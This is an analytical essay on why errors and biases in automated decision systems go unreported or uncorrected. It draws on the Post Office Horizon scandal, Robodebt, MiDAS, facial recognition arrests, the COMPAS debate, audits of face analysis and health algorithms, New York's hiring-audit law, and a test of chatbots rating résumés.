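Thousands of people joined the *Mobley v. Workday* lawsuit, which suggests that many people can suspect a system of error without complaining about it. Joining a lawsuit takes less effort than starting one, and it does not prove that the software harmed a particular person. But these applicants were willing to pursue a grievance once somebody had identified a possible cause and given them a way to act on it. Before that, anyone counting complaints may have assumed that many of them accepted the software's decision.

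### Competing explanations for silence

Perceived neutrality is therefore only one possible reason why people do not report errors, and the records support other reasons more directly. For applicants, the most basic reason is that many don't know a program was involved. Doctors are more likely to know they are using software, but may not know which part of a device uses AI or whether the AI affected the result.

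The best explanation for the missing reports of skewed results in medicine is that there is no suitable form for them. Without one, those reports would stay out of the database even if every doctor suspected the software of bias. Isolated errors usually do have a form, and lack of time is a more likely obstacle to reporting them. In Babic and colleagues' data, some manufacturers could not investigate a fault because the user refused to help or stopped replying. The Swiss survey did not ask physicians why they had stayed silent, so its results don't show how many were too busy.

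Fear of liability may discourage people from reporting AI errors, but this effect has been poorly measured. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 people working in healthcare in one Romanian network. Those who knew more about the legal rules for AI errors felt more confident about explaining, documenting and reporting one (a correlation of 0.49, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). This suggests that uncertainty about the rules discourages reporting. But the study measured confidence rather than actual reports, and people who were already confident may have been more inclined to learn the rules.

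These explanations can all be true at once. A tired doctor who thinks a program has no reason to be unfair may be less willing to spend twenty minutes on a report than an equally tired doctor who suspects it of being unfair. The records cannot show whether this happens, because they don't include what the doctor believed or the errors that nobody reported. Records of judges' overrides do include the cases where nobody objected, but they don't measure what the judges believed either.

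Recalls could help fill part of this gap. When a manufacturer recalls a program for a known fault, its logs may show which hospitals and patients the fault affected. Researchers could then count how many of the affected users had reported the problem before the recall, and ask all of them whether they had known AI was involved, had time to report the problem and thought the program impartial. Users' memories would be unreliable once they had learned of the fault from the recall, so it would be better to ask about impartiality when a hospital first installs the program and compare the answers with later reports. If users who considered the program impartial reported fewer of the same known errors than other users with equal time and the same reporting form, that belief would be a much more likely cause of the difference.

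## Case histories: computer evidence, benefit-fraud systems and facial recognition

Courts and public inquiries can demand internal emails, complaint files and fault logs that researchers rarely see, so case histories can show what officials knew while a system was still making errors. But these cases became famous because the errors went uncorrected for years, and there is no comparison group of systems whose owners trusted them just as firmly but fixed them quickly. The cases therefore cannot show how often trust in machines delays correction. The accounting and benefit systems described here also followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

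### What went wrong with Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as small businesses, recorded their sales on it. If their cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected them to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result.

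The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the software's faults and the years in which they occurred. Three of the faults that the court examined show how a false shortfall could arise:

- **Callendar Square.** Terminals in the same branch sometimes failed to share data. A clerk who could not see a transfer that a colleague had already entered might enter it again. The fault, named after a branch in Falkirk, lasted from 2000 to 2006.
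- **Receipts and payments mismatch.** In 2010, a discrepancy could vanish from a branch's own accounts if the user cancelled at a certain point, but stay in the Post Office's central records. About 60 branches had this problem.
- **Dalmellington.** In 2015, a screen failed to close after a user recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The user pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches.

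Sub-postmasters could notice a shortfall at once but not trace it, because they saw only their own branch's figures. Many rang the Post Office's helpline. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Horizon's screens offered no way to dispute a shortfall. A sub-postmaster who wanted to open the next day had to pay it or agree to "settle centrally", and the Post Office then treated the shortfall as a debt.

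The Post Office's own investigator reported finding no evidence of theft by Hamilton, but prosecutors charged her with theft. They later accepted a guilty plea to false accounting and insisted that she not blame the computer, so the record contained a confession instead of a report of a computer fault.

Many sub-postmasters also say the helpline told them nobody else was having trouble. That claim became harder to defend in 2009, when *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after refusing to accept Horizon's figures, then formed a campaign group, and 555 people eventually sued. The High Court managed their claims together under an order made in March 2017 (High Court, 2019). Theft or carelessness could have caused a shortfall at one branch, but hundreds of similar accounts from people who had never met were much harder to explain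 that way.

The proof came from Fujitsu's own files, including a log of known errors that its engineers kept and the Post Office at first resisted handing over. The claimants' computer expert searched the log and many thousands of fault tickets for problems that could change a branch's accounts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that the company's staff could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser called the Post Office's defence "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 replacement also had serious faults.

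Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties need to advance "a realistic case" with careful evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

Fujitsu's engineers had therefore noticed faults, attributed them to the software and recorded them, often within weeks. The correction process failed after these first steps, between the engineers' log and the courtroom.

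### Whether the Post Office believed its computer

Some of the Post Office's documents show staff protecting Horizon's reputation, whatever they privately thought of it. In August 2010 a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote a paper defending the system. He argued against an independent review partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and "any perception that POL [Post Office Limited] doubts its own systems" would halt its prosecutions. According to notes of a meeting with Fujitsu that year about the mismatch fault, branches might lose confidence in Horizon if they learned of the fault, and it could affect current court cases.

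In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster from Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would discourage other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

The Post Office was less able to plead ignorance of Horizon's bugs after July 2013, when a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised it that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known of bugs and failed to mention them in evidence. It largely stopped prosecuting people on the basis of Horizon's figures, but it did not show Clarke's advice to those it had already convicted, and it fought the civil claim for years. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, telling the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million on defending "the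 indefensible".

Belief in Horizon's reliability probably mattered too. Williams found that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. "Should have known" could include people who sincerely trusted Horizon and never looked for reasons to doubt it. Williams also noted that witnesses were very reluctant to accept that it could err. Nigel Railton, the chair of the Post Office (2025), has said that it "did not listen to postmasters". The inquiry's final report should include more about who knew what, but Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date and described even that as unlikely.

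People mainly believed that Horizon was accurate, and they had no need to consider whether accounting software favoured anyone. Perceived neutrality may still have affected trials in which jurors had to choose between the word of a sub-postmaster accused of theft and a computer printout, because only the sub-postmaster had a motive to lie, but no one appears to have asked the jurors whether this influenced them.

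Even a justified belief that Horizon was generally accurate could have been misleading. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce one account a month and Horizon creates a false shortfall in one account out of 2,000. It is right 99.95% of the time but still creates 72 false shortfalls a year. If theft also causes a shortfall in one account out of 2,000, then half of the shortfalls that reach investigators are false, leaving aside ordinary counting mistakes. A prosecutor could therefore truthfully tell a jury that the system works well almost everywhere without having shown that the defendant stole anything.

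### The presumption that a computer was working

A change in English law made such prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission recommended it. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

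The Law Commission had thought section 69 burdensome and not very useful. It accepted an argument that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from mistakes in data entry. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect. They did not hold for Horizon, where the false shortfalls were easy to see but nothing on the screen indicated that software had caused them.

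A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But in practice, the defendant needs evidence that the computer's owner holds. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for Horizon records before her trial and received only some of them. The Post Office, which was prosecuting her, owned Horizon and controlled most of the evidence that could have answered the charge.

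Ministers were slow to reconsider the rule. In May 2022, more than two years after Fraser's judgment, a justice minister said there were "no plans to review the presumption", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). The minister's reasons were that it applied widely and that defendants could rebut it. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. It suggested that a reform should cover accounting programs such as Horizon and fraud-detection software, but exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Many cases about fraud, sexual offences and driving involve digital material, and the ministry was concerned that proving every device worked could slow the courts.

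In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, saying that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Parallel Parliament). She withdrew the proposal, and in March she withdrew a milder one, which would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. In the March debate Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, said that criminal courts in France, Germany and India had not "ground to a halt" under the stricter rules described in a minister's letter (Parallel Parliament).

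Ministers chose to change court rules instead of the law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. It then approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The drafts are meant to promote compliance with existing law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. That section requires proof that the information a person entered into a machine was accurate, but it keeps the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Horizon's worst errors arose inside the software, after sub-postmasters had entered correct figures.

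*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) had placed the computer-evidence amendments in that part, so the presumption that computers work correctly remained in place after that round of changes. Baroness Kidron had asked in March how a defendant could challenge a computer's evidence "without having proper access to the system", and new wording on hearsay would not by itself give defendants that access.

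### Averaged incomes in Michigan and Australia

Two benefit systems made a similar arithmetical mistake, and innocent people had to prove they had done nothing wrong. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. It sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for one month and then claimed benefits seemed to have earned wages while unemployed. MiDAS sent the person an online questionnaire, often to an account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within about ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

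The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. It found that 85% of roughly 40,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement was therefore a weak safeguard, though the 44% error rate doesn't prove that staff deferred to the machine, since they may have handled different kinds of cases.

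Errors in Michigan's automated benefit-fraud system went unnoticed at first because some people learned they had been accused only when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. Lawyers who represented several claimants saw a pattern that the individual clients had missed. They sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year. It later repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

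Officials may have believed that MiDAS was accurate when they launched it. They also had financial reasons not to check it closely, since automation saved staff time and penalties brought in money. The public record contains much more about those incentives than about whether officials trusted the system.

The evidence on motives is better for Robodebt, the Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, because a royal commission questioned ministers and officials under oath. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while receiving benefits. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat the student as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. People with irregular incomes,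 such as casual workers and students, were at risk of this error.

The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. Unlike most refused job applicants, these people could recognise the mistake from their own payslips, and many complained. Tribunals cancelled individual debts, and in 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against those rulings, so no court considered the method. The department went on using it for everyone else.

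Deanna Amato, a legal-aid client, challenged her debt in Australia's Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised refunds.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging would need a change in the law, but that the proposal put to cabinet left out the warning. In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. Some staff may have trusted the calculation, but those who kept the scheme going had been told of its central flaw. Expected budget savings and a wish to avoid embarrassment explain their conduct better than a belief that computers are impartial.

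### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Police officers' belief in the machine seems to have played a larger part in wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. The software compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and lists the most similar faces. If it wrongly matched a stranger once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs would return about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit was in the database.

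In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had returned an old driving-licence photograph of him as a possible match for a blurred image from the shop's camera. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up, which they showed to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked Williams, which seemed to confirm the match. But the software had chosen him because he resembled the man in the video, and the same resemblance was likely to mislead the contractor.

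When Williams held the camera image beside his face, the detectives could see that it showed someone else. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong. The error was easy to recognise, but before arresting him nobody had carefully compared the two faces or asked where Williams had been.

*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that US police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition matches. It found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a match without gathering independent evidence against them. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match". In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure, although he was much taller and heavier than the man the victim had described. His case brings the known total to at least nine, but the true total is probably higher, because police often don't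 tell defendants that they used the software, and defendants who plead guilty may never find out.

The phrase "100% match" is better evidence of belief than anything in the benefit cases, but it expresses confidence in the software's accuracy and doesn't show whether the officer thought the software impartial. Detroit's police chief did not share that confidence, saying in 2020 that the software alone would fail to identify the right person at least 95% of the time. Detectives also save work by treating a match as the end of an investigation, and secrecy about the search makes it harder for anyone to catch them doing this.

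The belief that software is impartial matters more to whether people notice the racial skew in these errors. Most people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match are Black. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many facial recognition programs produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. A detective looking at a single match cannot see that pattern, and might dismiss a complaint of racial bias on the grounds that software has no feelings about race.

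Williams settled his lawsuit in 2024. Under the agreement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must also review past cases that used the technology. The review is the more unusual requirement because it covers people who never complained.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

A court can also try to weaken judges' faith in a machine without banning it, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included a high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret.

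The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let a score decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also ordered that any sentencing report containing one must warn the judge that:

- the company treats the method as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs each factor;
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
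- nobody had checked the program's accuracy on Wisconsin's own population;
- some studies had questioned whether it wrongly rates more minority offenders as high risk, a dispute that ProPublica's analysis had made prominent;
- the program's makers had designed it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings concern systematic errors, but they do not help the judge decide what to do with a particular defendant's score. A judge warned that the program may score Black defendants too high still does not know by how much, or whether this defendant's score is too high. The case-by-case warnings in the follow-up to the trial by Qazi and colleagues at least identified specific answers to check.

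*Loomis* is also weak evidence that judges think risk scores are neutral. The sentencing judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the override figures from Virginia and New York show that judges often disregard such advice. The ruling left Loomis unable to examine the method, so he had no way to find any error in his score.

### A proposed US rule on machine evidence

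US federal judges have considered requiring whoever wants to use a machine's output to show that it is reliable. Rule 702 requires an expert witness's methods to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply if a party submits a program's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to such evidence.

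The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already receiving AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

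In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. Its rewritten draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result, and would require a party to notify its opponent before using such evidence. LexVisio reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Utah's own rule on machine-generated evidence had already taken effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

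The redrafted federal rule would reverse the English presumption for the evidence it covers by requiring the party relying on the machine to show that it was reliable. But the committee narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to "artificial intelligence" after many people complained that the first term was too broad. The new definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the rule applies only where a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. An accounting program like Horizon, which adds up a branch's sales and cash, might well fall outside the rule. The rule would also have applied too late to help Robert Williams, because it governs evidence at trial and prosecutors dropped his case before then.

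## How organisations respond to audits

A court can weigh evidence about a machine's reliability only if somebody has tested the machine. An audit can provide that test, and it can find a skew that no single applicant or defendant could see. But an audit doesn't repair the system, and a company that receives a bad result may fix the system, dispute the method, withdraw the product, publish only part of what it knows, or say nothing.

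### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The clearest record of repair comes from software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, a different task from the face matching that led to Robert Williams's arrest. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++. The study used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. Each program misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The overall error rates, which ranged from 6% to 12%, did not show this gap.

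The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing them. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
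| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three audited companies had released better versions, and outsiders measured the improvement with the same photographs. The audit may not have caused all of the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so their programs may also have been improving without an audit, from a worse starting point. The audited companies also knew which kind of photograph the researchers would use, and a program can improve more on a familiar test than on other photographs.

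Companies' public replies were a poor guide to what they did. Megvii did not respond publicly to the first audit, yet its error rate fell the most. IBM replied in detail and reported that its new version misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in its own test, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. Amazon disputed the second audit, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version and tested a different feature from the one that identifies people.

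Some of these companies later withdrew products. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its program, then extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's gender. The 2020 decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several. Withdrawing a product prevents only future errors, and the company then has little reason to look for people the product has already harmed.

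### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had enough access to find the cause of a racial bias, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could see only the programs' answers. They obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, the data used to calculate those scores, and the patients' later health and costs. The hospital used the scores to choose people for extra care, and automatically put forward anyone in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

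The program did not use race. Its developer had designed it to predict each patient's costs as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program therefore ranked them as less needy. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

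The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In that sample, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Journalists identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum had worked with the researchers in private, but a spokesperson later publicly denied that the algorithm was biased and said the hospital had used it incorrectly. The 84% improvement came from an experimental version, and the study does not show how many hospitals went on to use it.

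### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS risk score, rejected ProPublica's audit, *Machine Bias* (2016), outright. Angwin, Larson and colleagues had compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with police and court records for the next two years. Among defendants who were not charged again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

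In their reply for Northpointe, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) argued that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely the person is to reoffend. On that measure the program treated the groups similarly, because 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated higher risk were charged again.

Both sets of figures were correct. Suppose a program rates two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the program rates 60% of the future reoffenders as high-risk, and 60% of the people it rates high-risk reoffend.

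- In the first group it rates 500 people as high risk, of whom 300 reoffend and 200 do not. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 people who would not have reoffended.
- In the second group it rates 300 people as high risk, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not. Those 120 are only 17% of the 700 people who would not have reoffended.

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but a person in the first group who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive one. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) expresses this relation as an equation. If *r* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates high risk, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk is [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *c*. When *r* differs between groups, an imperfect program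 cannot make the other three quantities equal for both. In Broward County, *r* was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, although these figures count new charges, which also depend on whom the police arrest.

The two sides disagreed about which kind of equality matters, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Northpointe's measure fits the ordinary idea of a neutral machine, whose scores mean the same for everybody. Someone who starts with that idea is likely to think the company has answered the charge. ProPublica's measure reflects what a harmless defendant cares about, which is the chance of being wrongly labelled. Northpointe (later renamed Equivant) did not accept that the scores needed repair for this reason, and courts went on using them.

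### What New York's hiring law requires

Researchers and journalists carried out those audits by choice, but New York City requires audits of certain hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which characteristics it will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

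The New York law requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an invented example in the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. Under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer might face a claim under other laws.

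For tools that give scores, auditors instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large skew among the people an employer considers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

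Audits under the law need to cover only race and sex. The law also applies only to tools in which a computer has at least partly chosen the inputs or their weights. The age limits that the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup were rules that people had written, so the law would probably not have applied to that software. Even if it had, an audit would not have had to examine age.

### Why a missing audit proves little

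Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool or may still have been looking for an auditor, and others may have put the report where the students did not find it. Many had probably decided that the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they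 describe their hiring. The study calls this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

Other employers knew their results and kept them private. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law or studied it closely. *Null Compliance* reports that several of the auditors interviewed had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One explanation is that employers with bad results did not publish them, though the figures cannot prove this.

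An employer has a financial reason to withhold a poor audit result. The fines for doing so could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a much larger claim. The researchers also knew of one employer that had posted low ratios for two groups and then removed the report, though they could not establish why. Another employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which kept it within the law, but still used them for jobs elsewhere.

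### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit.

Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, some for very small groups, so a single low ratio is weak evidence of discrimination. High ratios could be just as unreliable, because 83% of the audits were missing data on race or sex for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

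Leaving out people whose race or sex is unknown can change an audit's result. The city's invented example leaves out 250 of them. If just 22 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 out of 412, or 41%, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.84 to just under 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the extremes for real audits by assuming that everyone with missing details belonged to one group. On that assumption, which they accept is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that people with missing details resembled the known applicants.

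Some audits barely examined the tool. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used them. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same product, so a company's published audit may contain little or no information about its own hiring.

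Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the problem to gaps in the city's rules. The rules specify the ratios but leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the program, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer must commission the audit but often rents the software and cannot see how it works either.

Repeat audits often failed to show whether tools had improved. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. Reports also often lacked a version number, so a reader who found both could not tell whether the tool had changed or only the applicants had.

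### Complaints that did not reach the regulator

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and was earlier reported to have received none. The state comptroller later reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the reviewers called the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Applicants who tried to report a tool they suspected was unfair could have failed in the same way, which may help explain the lack of complaints.

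The department had also looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. These were procedural failures, and the review contains no evidence that officials overlooked problems because they believed the software was impartial.

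The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to expect stricter enforcement, though their firm conducts audits and would gain from it.

### A tool that passes because it cannot judge

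A published audit can also make software seem more neutral than the test justifies. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing. They found no published audit in which it had marked a tool as failing. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Soon after the law took effect, news reports described the law as making companies prove that their software was not sexist or racist. A rejected applicant or a recruiter who believed these descriptions would have less reason to suspect the tool. None of these studies measured whether readers became less suspicious.

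A more basic problem is that a parity test compares results between groups but doesn't check whether the tool can do its job. Given enough applicants, a tool that picked them at random would pass the New York audit almost perfectly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) looked for chatbots that could likewise pass a parity test without being able to rate job applicants, a task managers might give them. He tested 13 versions of eight free services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

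For the parity test, Webster wrote one résumé for each of three jobs: finance director, human-resources manager and head of a bank-card company's fraud division. He put 18 names on each, chosen to suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and asked each chatbot three times to rate every version from 1 to 100. He also submitted copies without names. Several chatbots' ratings changed with the name, though in no consistent direction. One version of Gemini rated the underqualified applicant for the fraud job lower with any name than with none, and it lowered the human-resources applicant's rating by nearly 15 points when the name suggested a white man.

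The fast version of Grok looked much fairer. Names made no difference to its average ratings for two of the jobs and lowered them by less than five points for the third. Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human-resources job, a version of ChatGPT gave the human-resources applicant 83, the fraud applicant 61 and the finance applicant 24. Grok gave the same applicants 92, 92 and 89. Across all the pairings, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's.

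A further test suggested why. Webster wrote a résumé for a service-industry worker with no experience in finance, and a second one full of financial terms used nonsensically. The second mentioned, for example, overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok scored the first résumé 15 out of 100 for the finance director's job and the second 92. ChatGPT gave both low ratings and identified the second as incoherent.

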